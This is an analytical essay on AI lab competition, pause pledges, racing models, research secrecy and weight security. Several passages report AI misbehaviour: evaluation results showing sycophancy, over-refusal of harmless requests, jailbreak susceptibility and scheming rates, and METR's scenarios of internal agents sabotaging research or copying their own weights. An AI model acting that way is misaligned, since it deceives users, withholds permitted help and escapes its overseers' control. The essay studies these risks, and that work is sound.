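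Hardening computers also does nothing to stop a new disease. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance (Pt. 1)* reports that people in biosecurity often think attackers now have the advantage, and hope that new technology will reverse this. OpenAI has a programme for this purpose called Rosalind Biodefense. The essay says the approach has merit, but argues that much of its popularity rests on a misunderstanding of what an offence–defence balance is. A careful lab that gives its best systems to defenders probably lowers d somewhat while rogue systems are weak, but nobody has shown that it would do so against an AI much more capable than the people and systems opposing it.

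### Whether a careful lab should be in the race

Each of these ways to influence rivals works better for a lab with frontier models, the most capable of their time. Such a lab can test safety methods on the systems that need them, and governments and competitors have more reason to listen to it. This is the main argument for a safety-minded company building the technology it fears.

The formula shows a difficulty with that argument. Four careless labs with a 10% risk each have a total risk of 34%. If a perfectly safe fifth lab joins them, the total stays at 34%, because the newcomer neither adds nor removes risk. It improves on the table's first row only if it replaces a careless lab that would otherwise have existed. A more realistic newcomer, careful but with a 5% risk, raises the total to 38%. To offset that increase, it has to reduce the risk from each of its four rivals from 10% to about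 8.8%.

That is a modest improvement, and copied safeguards alone might achieve it. But the newcomer may also make its rivals more dangerous. Its products can attract investment to the whole field, its published results can help others catch up, and every extra competitor close behind gives the leaders a reason to hurry. (The model of racing teams discussed below, under resources, covers this last effect.) If the rivals' risk rises to 12%, the total risk with the newcomer is 43%, and the world would have been safer without it.

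Nobody knows whether a careful company's good effects on the industry outweigh its bad ones, and a company that already earns money at the frontier is poorly placed to judge. The good effects, such as a rival's new safety framework, tend to be visible and easy to take credit for. The bad ones are spread across the industry, and the company can always say that the race would have been just as fast without it. Outsiders therefore have reason to look at what the company has promised to do when safety and competition conflict.

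### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

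The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to the second list, partly because one company may be unable to meet the higher safety levels. It could have kept the pledge and defined those levels so loosely that it would always comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

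A highly capable model, for the purposes of the pledges that remain, is roughly one that can take over or dramatically speed up AI research itself. Anthropic still promises to delay such models in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
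- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. It doesn't promise to delay when a careless competitor is level with it or close behind, which is the normal situation in a multipolar world.

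Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. The April revision made clear that the company may pause in other circumstances too. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) described this as a clarification that left the substance largely unchanged. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, repeats the main points of the argument about rivals word for word. In it, Anthropic says that even outside the listed cases it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This tells the public something about the company's intentions but leaves the decision entirely to the company.

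Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, defends the new version of the policy. He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He grants that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably. Years earlier, in *We're Not Ready*, he had described one kind of pause that he guessed would be bad. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments make no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

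Critics saw a broken promise, or one that had never meant much. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Yudkowsky's comment that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the policy. He asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. One reader was willing to give him credit but asked where he had said so in advance.

Another exchange, in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concerned an earlier explanation of such policies. The explanation said that developers would, if needed, delay a model until the safeguards were ready. One commenter admitted that this doesn't explicitly promise to pause alone, but thought it would be strange to read it as "unless other groups are not also delaying". The same explanation also said that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone. Supporters of these policies recognized this limit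 early on. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* supported Anthropic's first RSP partly because it made a pause more likely, but argued that voluntary commitments were no substitute for regulation.

The formula shows a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. A lab that stops adds no risk of its own, so stopping makes the world less safe only if the lab's presence was lowering the risk elsewhere. As with the newcomer, a lab at 5% does better by going on than by stopping only if it keeps each of its four rivals, which would otherwise be at 10%, at 8.8% or below. Anthropic may well have that much influence, but its policy asserts the benefit without estimating it. The claim that a lab which pauses can't do safety research is also too strong for a short pause, since the lab would keep its staff and existing models. It becomes more convincing the longer the pause lasts and the further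 the lab falls behind.

The critics also point out that, after the change, a rival that expects Anthropic to continue whenever a competitor is careless has one less reason to be careful itself. The promise to match careful competitors does reward restraint, but it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them, and one secretive lab is enough to make that impossible. Unless the labs can verify each other's safeguards well enough to coordinate a slowdown, the only firm promise to delay is for a company with a clear lead, and it lasts no longer than the lead.

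## Resources: from a lead over rivals to spare capacity for safety work

The sixth trait, requisite resources, depends more than the others on what rivals are doing, because Yudkowsky measures a project's resources by the lead they produce. At the adequate level, the project has a two-year lead, and it isn't obvious that its competitors could catch up even if they concentrated on the same work. At the "excellent" level, much of the research community sees one project as the place for good people to go and thinks competing with it would be unwise.

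### What the lead was for

He expected the adequate project to go through a dangerous period of at least a year, when it would have an AGI but could not yet align it well enough to carry out the act that stops everyone else. During that time, anyone who removed the safety measures from that system and ran it at full power could destroy the world immediately, and a careless rival with a similar system wouldn't need the extra year.

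Yudkowsky also expected careful developers to be slower throughout development, because they would often have to choose between a more capable system and one they could understand. He thought these choices made success practically impossible for a project without a reasonably long lead.

The project needed two years because it had to get through the dangerous year and act before the next project arrived. If it doesn't intend to stop its rivals, much of the justification for that figure is gone.

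A lab still needs slack, meaning time, staff and computing power that it can give to safety without dropping out of the race. A lead is one source of slack. Suppose a lab is L months ahead and moves a share f of its capacity from making its models more capable to making them safe. If its progress slows by the same share, its nearest rival gains f months on it every month and catches up after L/f months. A lab with a four-month lead can therefore move all its capacity to safety for four months, or a fifth of it for 20 months, and either way do the equivalent of four months of safety work by the whole lab.

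This is crude, because a lab that gives up a fifth of its computing power probably loses less than a fifth of its speed. But it shows that the length of the lead limits the total amount of safety work, though the lab can choose how to spread it out. Some research takes years however many people work on it, and some requires the newest model.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition affects safety, in which several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but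 a team can gain more by skimping on safety when μ is small.

Each team values building safe AI itself at 1, a rival building it at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

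Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 start at the same safety level s, and neither knows how capable either team is. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by a point. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, because s is the chance that the winning AI is safe, and a rival's safe AI is worth nothing to it. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the extra point of risk in those cases lowers its expected payoff by half a point. The team therefore gains from the cut whenever s is above one half. Both teams end up at s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. For n teams, the result is s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

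Now suppose the two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 and 0.6. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.4, and the weaker team could beat it with a safety level just under 0.2. That would give the weaker team almost a 20% chance of a safe AI of its own, which it prefers to losing. The stronger team therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where its rival can't overtake it even with no precautions, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

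In this version, the leader's safety level is the gap between the top two teams divided by their enmity. If enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, the same gap of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. This is because the weaker team now has something to lose if it replaces a fairly safe winner with a dangerous one. A lead gives a lab room for safety in this model, and halving the enmity doubles that room.

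The table shows results from the paper's formulas for two and five teams, with μ = 1. Each percentage is the risk of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
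| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three columns. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, share technology, agree on common aims or merge. Critch's warning about plans to shut down competitors is relevant because a lab that fears an attack will presumably feel more enmity towards the attacker.

Adding teams usually increases the risk. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team seldom beats four others.

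The researchers were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions. Labs now publish test results for their models and outsiders rank them, so the last column seems closest to the present situation. The researchers don't simply recommend secrecy, though, because it can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

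The assumption that matters most for a multipolar world is that the race ends with the first AI, so only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers carry on, each adds its own risk, and a safe winner doesn't protect anyone from them. But in a real market the second-placed company can still do well, so it has less reason to risk everything to come first. In the model, teams also know exactly how much danger they are accepting. A lab that thinks the danger is exaggerated will cut safety further than the model predicts. Safety also always slows teams down in the model, although customers will pay for some kinds of it, such as a system that reliably follows instructions. Nobody has measured μ or e for real labs, so I would trust the direction of these effects more than the percentages.

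### How far ahead the leaders are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many test results into a single score for each AI model. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead was about seven weeks. In some of these changes, a lab may have overtaken its own earlier model. Globaia, which charts the same index, counts 12 changes from one lab to another since GPT-4.

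A lead over rivals can be tiny. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, ProPakistani reported. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a one-point lead amounts to less than four weeks of progress.

Gaps between groups of developers are longer. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This may slightly understate the gap, because the average difference in score was 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at the usual pace. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

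None of these leads comes near the two years that Yudkowsky called adequate. GPT-4's one-year lead would have reached his "improving" level at best, and a seven-week lead is about a fifteenth of two years. The index is an imperfect measure of lead time, because a lab may have a stronger model that it hasn't released, or enough chips to pull ahead later. Still, a lab that planned its safety work around a two-year lead would be relying on a lead that no released model has had since at least 2023.

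### How much time politics can buy

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. More political will means more lead time to use for safety:

- Plan A: countries cooperate closely, and developers get about ten years for safety work while AI advances slowly.
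- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years.
- Plan C: the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems, perhaps by rather "janky" methods.
- Plan D: company leaders give little support, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.
- Plan E: hardly anyone makes an effort, so the priority is to create political will.

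He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. By July 2026 he had raised the figure for Plan A to about 19% and left Plan D at about 45%. These are one researcher's judgements, and they don't isolate the effect of time. A world with enough political will for Plan A would probably also have stricter rules and more people working on safety. The later figures still imply that the risk in such a world would be less than half the risk under Plan D.

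The measured gaps suggest that Plan C will be hard to carry out, because the median stay at the top is shorter than two months, the low end of the plan's range. Plan B needs a longer lead than American labs already have over Chinese ones. If the US government made all its labs act together, it could use a lead of about seven months, but it would have to lengthen that lead to reach even one year. One way would be to slow China down, and a later version of Plan B includes sabotage against China, according to Timewell.

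### What labs set aside for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, over four years, to a new "Superalignment" team that would work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never supplied the promised amount.

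The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a company doubles its computing power every year, a fifth of the original amount is only 2.5% of the total after three years. The wording left unclear whether the team could use that fifth at any one time or had to spread it over the four years.

A larger safety budget doesn't necessarily mean more spare capacity for safety work. A company can count as safety spending the filters that stop its chatbot from embarrassing it, although it would have paid for them anyway to protect its product. A better indicator would be who gets the chips when a safety team and a product team want the same ones in the same week. If the product team always gets them, the safety team has only leftover capacity, whatever its official share.

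In other labs, safety staff may start with little money or influence. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines such a company, which is rushed and whose leaders largely dismiss the danger of misaligned AI, but where about ten employees take it seriously. Their measures have to be cheap, use little computing power and cause colleagues little trouble, or the company will reverse them. They can gather evidence of danger, put some protections in place and do alignment research.

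*Ten people on the inside* argues that ten thoughtful people inside a company could still reduce the risk substantially. Because many more worried researchers will be outside the company than inside it, the essay recommends that outsiders prepare research the insiders can use. This would give the ten some spare capacity that the company hadn't paid for, but they would still need enough computing power and permission to use it on the company's own models.

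### Slack without a lead

A lab can lose first place and still be able to compete. Anthropic led the Epoch index with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and did not lead it again until June 2026, but it kept the staff, money and computing power to return to the top. It could not have returned if its rivals had always been able to turn first place into permanent control of the market. A rich lab can therefore pay for safety work while it is behind, provided its owners are patient. It is hard to predict how long they will stay patient, and a lab that needs new investment every year may have less spare capacity than its position suggests.

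Regulation can create slack for every lab at once. If the law required the two racing teams, with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, to choose a safety level of 0.9, their scores would fall to 0 and −0.3. The stronger team would still win, but the risk of disaster would drop from 70% to 10%. The most capable team wins in every equilibrium the paper describes, so the teams give up safety without changing the order in which they finish.

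Real laws don't bind every lab. If an American rule slowed American labs by 20%, their average lead of seven months over Chinese labs would last about 35 months by the arithmetic above. It would last longer if Chinese labs learn a lot from American models, because slowing American labs would then slow Chinese labs too. A complete halt in the United States alone would use up the lead in seven months. Lawmakers who worry about China could therefore keep a steady requirement in place for longer than a complete halt.

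An agreement could provide far more time than any existing lead, if each member could check that the others were complying. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe this as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. Several companies in different countries would reach similar levels of capability, so each would have years for safety work without being far ahead of the others. *AI 2040* recommends this deal but doesn't predict that governments will agree to it.

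Labs may also get more safety work out of the same lead by having AI do the research, as Christiano hopes, but their rivals will use AI too. Suppose a lab has a four-month lead, and AI then makes all research ten times faster. The rival needs about 12 days to catch up, and in that time the lab can do as much safety research as it would once have done in four months, so it has gained nothing. It gains only if AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the rival's work on capabilities. If the rival's work becomes ten times faster and safety research 20 times faster, the lab can use its lead to do safety research that would once have taken eight months. If safety research becomes only five times faster, the lab can do only what would once have taken two months.

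The second case is a serious possibility. A developer can often test quickly whether a change has made a model more capable, but may need much longer to tell whether the model is safe or has only learned to look safe. If people have to check the AI's safety research, they will slow it down, and extra computing power won't make them read faster. A lab in this position would need experienced safety staff in place before the acceleration began, because it couldn't recruit and train them in 12 days.

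## Research closure: what to keep secret and from whom

A lead that rests on better ideas lasts only until rivals have the same ideas. This is why Yudkowsky put research closure on his list, although AI researchers usually publish their work. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, since papers build a reputation. Talented young researchers have the most to gain from showing what they can do, so a lab that forbids publication may lose some of the people it most wants to hire.

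### Why the memo demands secrecy

Yudkowsky based the demand for secrecy on the dangerous period of a year or more before the pivotal act, when the project's AGI could destroy the world if someone removed its safeguards. He thought the world would certainly end if the code leaked to the public during that time, and would very probably end if it leaked to several governments or companies, because at least one government would misjudge the alignment problem and each would fear the others.

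He worried about leaked ideas as well as leaked code. He guessed that other people could use the project's key ideas to build an AGI in less time and with a tenth of the labour, and that nobody would be able to align the result. By that guess, if the careful project had needed 300 researchers for five years, a team of 50 could build the dangerous version in three. He doesn't explain how he arrived at a tenth.

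At his "token" level of closure, staff accept that some colleagues want to keep code and ideas from outsiders, but in practice somebody always objects that another lab will publish something similar in six months. At the "improving" level, the people who understand why secrecy matters form a closed group within the project, with the leaders' approval, and nobody suspects them of boasting or trying to get out of writing papers. At the "adequate" level, everyone on the project agrees with closure, and even insiders learn only what they need to know.

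One reader of Yudkowsky's memo pointed out that it doesn't explain how to teach people to keep a secret. Another replied that governments have taught this passably for decades, and that a project could test its staff by offering someone a bonus for getting restricted information from another section. Ideally, that section would report the suspicious questions.

The project needs secrecy only until the pivotal act succeeds, because afterward nobody else is free to use a leaked idea. A lab that leaves its rivals running never reaches a point where leaks stop mattering. Its secrets will probably come out eventually, so closure is useful only for what the lab, or the world, can do with the delay.

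Yudkowsky treats closure as a single quality, but a lab can be open about some things and closed about others. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and Bostrom's paper considers several of them separately. For a lab without a plan to halt its rivals, the case for secrecy depends on whether the information is a way to make models more capable, a way to make them safer, or a fact about a system the lab already has.

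### Methods that make models more capable

Under the pivotal-act plan, a project keeps its capability methods secret partly so that it can act before anyone else. Without that plan, this reason disappears, but the project still needs slack to work on safety, which is central to Bostrom's argument. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. The leader then can't stop to build and test controls without losing its place, and in a large enough group of competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

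Bostrom makes the same point about safety measures that slow a system down. A lab with a long lead might accept an AI that runs at a hundredth of the speed while the lab looks for a better method. In a close race, the lab would have to give up either the safety measure or its place in the race.

The sceptic at Yudkowsky's token level, who says that someone else will publish the idea in six months anyway, has a serious point. Suppose two labs each make one discovery every three months, each discovery is worth a month of progress, and a lab needs six months to work out one that the other has kept secret. If only the first lab keeps secrets, it always has two discoveries that the second lacks, so it leads by two months. If both keep secrets, neither leads, but each is two months behind where it would be if they shared everything. If a secret lasts only three months, the lead in the first case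 and the delay in the second both fall to one month.

If every lab keeps its research secret, none may gain an advantage, but the secrecy may still slow them all a little, which helps if the world needs time to prepare. Bostrom thinks openness plausibly speeds up AI development, though he expects small changes in openness to have only a modest effect. He also suspects that extra openness helps capability research more than safety research, because safety researchers would share much of their work anyway.

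In 2026, the labs with the strongest closed models withhold the weights and most details of training, but the best open-weight models have trailed them by an average of only four months on the Epoch index. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in computing power, so secrecy alone may account for less than four months. A lab that sells access to a model also lets competitors study its answers, which secrecy about training cannot prevent.

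Computing power also limits who can use a leak. Yudkowsky's estimate of a tenth refers to labour, and saving labour doesn't let a small group build AGI if training takes an enormous data centre. The few rivals that own such data centres benefit most, and a careful lab in a multipolar world has most reason to worry about them. A leak can also increase the number of these rivals. In the earlier example, five careless labs with a 10% risk each have a total risk of 41%, and a sixth would raise it to 47%.

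Closure can't stop researchers from leaving, either. A reader named Ofer wrote under Yudkowsky's memo that even with adequate closure and excellent security, researchers may quit and use what they have learned at a competitor or their own company. A lab can limit how much each person takes with them by restricting what they know. But it can't keep its main results from the people who produce them, and rivals will want to hire those people.

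Bostrom suggests that a lab could publish now and close later. Results published long before AGI will have spread anyway by the time they become dangerous, so publishing them early does little harm. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever took a similar view in an email quoted by Willison (2024). He feared that if AI suddenly became far more powerful, someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use openly published work to build an unsafe system. So he thought OpenAI should share less as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. He took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed.

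This plan weakens the main political argument for openness. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that if everyone has AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest. Bostrom replies that a lab that may close whenever it likes hasn't made a credible promise to share. Openness could even help a small group seize control, because when ideas are shared, a few people might win by adding only the last one. A closed race favours large organisations that can make every discovery themselves.

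A lab that doesn't plan to halt its rivals still has reason to keep capability methods secret, mainly from the few competitors able to use them. But it should expect most of these secrets to last months rather than years. Yudkowsky's adequate level requires every employee to be in agreement and information to be restricted throughout the organisation, which is a lot of effort for such brief secrecy. The closed group at his "improving" level may be enough, except for a discovery that rivals are unlikely to make on their own.

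### Methods that make models safer

A project that is about to stop its rivals has little need to make them safer, but a lab that expects them to continue should want them to have any safety method that works. In the five-lab example, halving the risk at each rival reduced the total risk more than a flawless pivotal act that succeeded one time in five. The case for secrecy is therefore much weaker for safety methods than for capability methods.

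MIRI's Bensinger accepted part of this even within the pivotal-act plan. In the comments on Yudkowsky's memo, he wrote that, all else being equal, good outcomes are more likely if many people understand alignment than if only a few big organisations do. He made an exception for cases where spreading the knowledge would bring AGI much sooner. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't reveal too much about other things.

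That exception matters because many results help with both safety and capability. A rough way to sort them is to ask whether a developer with no interest in safety would adopt the method anyway. Such a developer would not add a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons, because it costs money and makes the product no more capable, but would train models to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI (2025) found that its reasoning models generally did best in safety tests, and considers reasoning useful for both capability and alignment.

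A lab with a result of this second kind can share it privately with the other leading labs, rather than publishing it or keeping it to itself. Those labs may already have the part that improves capability. Sharing privately gives the safety benefit to the companies that need it soonest without helping new competitors catch up.

Competition gives a company a reason to keep even pure safety methods secret, since customers will pay more for a system they can rely on. The company can say it is withholding a method because it might speed up rivals, when it really wants to protect its sales. Outsiders who haven't seen the method will find it hard to tell which reason is the real one.

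Bostrom also warns that developers who share code and algorithms will build similar systems, which may all have the same flaw. In the five-lab example, shared failures lowered the total risk, but the example assumed that one failure anywhere kills everyone. If the world relies on sound AI systems to contain a rogue one, a shared flaw could leave nobody with a sound system. Labs that adopt each other's safety methods therefore have some reason to keep several methods in use.

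In 2026 the leading labs publish safety frameworks, part of their safety research, and system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model and what it found. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) admit in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that companies do much of the work on alignment testing internally, and either don't publish it or publish it only after a long delay. As a result, labs learn less from each other and may all overlook the same problem.

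### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the exercise that Bowman and colleagues describe, Anthropic and OpenAI shared some of this work without handing over their models. In June and early July 2025, each company ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of its external safety filters for the other's testers.

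For the most laborious part of its tests, Anthropic had one of its models invent situations and play the users in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another Claude model then scored the behaviour without seeing which model it was judging, except in rare cases where a model identified itself. Bowman and colleagues found no badly misaligned model from either company, but every model did something worrying.

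GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack or making a bomb, more readily than the testers expected, and often a direct request was enough. The reasoning model o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most tests, but it refused harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model was sometimes sycophantic. In the more extreme cases, a model first advised a deluded user to seek help, then began to encourage the delusion after a few more messages.

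OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. In one case, Claude Opus 4 recognised that a user was trying to trick it into revealing a password, but revealed the password while explaining that it wouldn't fall for the trick.

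The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions designed to elicit made-up answers. The OpenAI reasoning models declined less often and made up more answers. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates in tests. Reasoning didn't always help, since Claude Opus 4 did worse with it than without.

Neither company treated these results as a precise ranking. Each knew its own models better, and Anthropic's testers couldn't read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, though some of the stranger scenarios covered situations its own tests did not. OpenAI had a reason to say that a competitor found few surprises. Still, the exercise suggests that rivals can check each other's safety work without exchanging weights or training methods. OpenAI thought that standard testing tools would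 make later rounds easier, and that independent evaluators, including the American and British government institutes, could help provide them.

All the models in the exercise were already on sale, so outsiders could at least try them to see how they behaved, which they can't do with a system that a lab uses only internally.

### Systems that outsiders don't know about

An AI model can endanger people before it is released. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) how an AI agent used inside a lab might sabotage research, copy its own weights to computers the lab doesn't control, or persuade people to help it. METR notes that some of this could happen even during training. Tests run just before release come too late to catch it. If the lab has kept the system secret, the public bears the risk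 without knowing about it or agreeing to it.

This kind of secrecy is less justified than the others, even under the pivotal-act plan. Bensinger expected that MIRI would want to announce an adequate project loudly to attract good researchers and funders, though he could imagine staying silent about details such as the state of its security. Without a plan to halt its rivals, a lab has no surprise action to protect, but its leaders may still have commercial and political motives to hide what they have.

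In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project guesses that a new ability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will try to keep their system secret for longer, while they use it to automate their research and build more powerful ones. He expects them to do this because they fear a public outcry, faster competitors and, privately, a government that might slow or shut down their project.

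Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the system was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is safe. If it were aligned, they would have unprecedented power, and might be tempted to use it to avoid prosecution for earlier reckless decisions. He also expects them to tell the US president the secret, because a president who already knows it will see a whistleblower as a traitor.

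In a comment on Yudkowsky's memo, a reader using the name CronoDAS objected to closure more generally, arguing that secrecy leads to groupthink and that every additional person who understands a project might notice that it is about to do something stupid. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from making the system more capable, but outside critics do more to correct mistakes about safety than about capabilities. This is because, as Bostrom points out, it is easier to deceive yourself about an AI's safety than about its abilities, since the world gives much more objective feedback on the abilities.

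Groupthink is a particular problem for the adequate project, where everyone agrees about secrecy and each person sees only part of the work. A flaw may come from how two parts of a system interact, and the person who could recognise it may not have permission to see both.

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He feared that openness would start an intense race, and that a developer who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power would win it. He now believes this race is already happening and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whatever a lab announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what a lab keeps secret, just as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while much of the US Congress did not.

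His argument has two weak points. A rival that is already working as hard as it can may still have precautions left to cut, and in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, information about capabilities increases the danger in this way. The point about espionage also applies more to governments than to companies. Another American lab probably knows less than the Chinese government about what its competitor has built, so an announcement could still make that lab move faster.

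Kokotajlo therefore proposes a compromise that keeps the weights secret but lets outsiders see what the system can do and question the people in charge. Once its models reach an agreed score on certain tests, a company would publish the results of its best internal system and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. It would also publish a safety case, a written argument that the system isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticise the safety case openly without approval. He estimates that this would bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to the safety case and the search for misalignment.

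One reader doubted that publicity would spread power more widely, because whoever chooses the goals of a superhuman AI has the power whether or not the public is watching. Kokotajlo concedes that the same tiny group would still make the decisions, but he hopes that a wider range of people would inform those decisions and that a secret takeover would become harder. His proposal does more to guard against honest mistakes about alignment, which outsiders can point out, than to stop leaders who understand the danger and go ahead anyway.

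System cards provide some of this information, but a lab usually publishes one when it releases a model, which may be months after its own staff began to use it. Publishing results for internal models sooner would remove much of that delay, but it would also show rivals how far ahead the lab is. A lab worried about this could first give the results to a government institute or an independent evaluator, who could raise the alarm without revealing the scores to competitors. Bostrom notes that developers may prefer to inform selected audiences, but adds that supporters of direct democracy would object to leaving such matters to experts and officials.

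## Operational security against theft

A lab can tell the public what its best model does and still keep its weights secret. Kokotajlo's proposal relies on this, since he wants thousands of outsiders to examine systems whose weights aren't released. The lab then has to protect the weights from some of the world's best spies, who would like to copy them.

Yudkowsky wanted every member of the adequate project to pass the kind of screening governments use for security clearances. The AGI would run in an air-gapped server room (one with no outside connection), never on a commercial cloud service.

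He demanded this because he expected that a leak in the year before the pivotal act would end the world. But the standard isn't absolute, since a government that made an exceptional effort might still succeed at theft.

### What a theft costs when several labs have similar systems

In a multipolar world, several projects already have dangerous systems, so one more copy no longer decides the outcome alone. The harm it does depends on who takes it. If the five labs from the earlier example each carry a 10% risk, the total is 41%. A thief who wasn't in the race and runs a stolen model with a 50% risk raises that total to 70%. If the five labs each carry a 50% risk, the same theft raises the total only from 97% to 98%.

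States are the thieves best able to steal from a lab, and some of them have AI projects that the formula already includes. A Chinese lab with stolen American weights could close the average seven-month gap in a day. Every American lab, even one with perfect security, would then lose its lead over that rival. Each lab thus pays the full cost of its own security while its competitors get part of the benefit, which is a reason to expect all of them to spend too little.

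A thief can also choose the easiest target. If five labs have comparable models and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one loses them is 67%. Perfect security at one lab lowers this to 59%. One lab's security therefore matters most when its model is clearly better than any model a thief could steal elsewhere or download for free. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models but beats some of them at certain tasks, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

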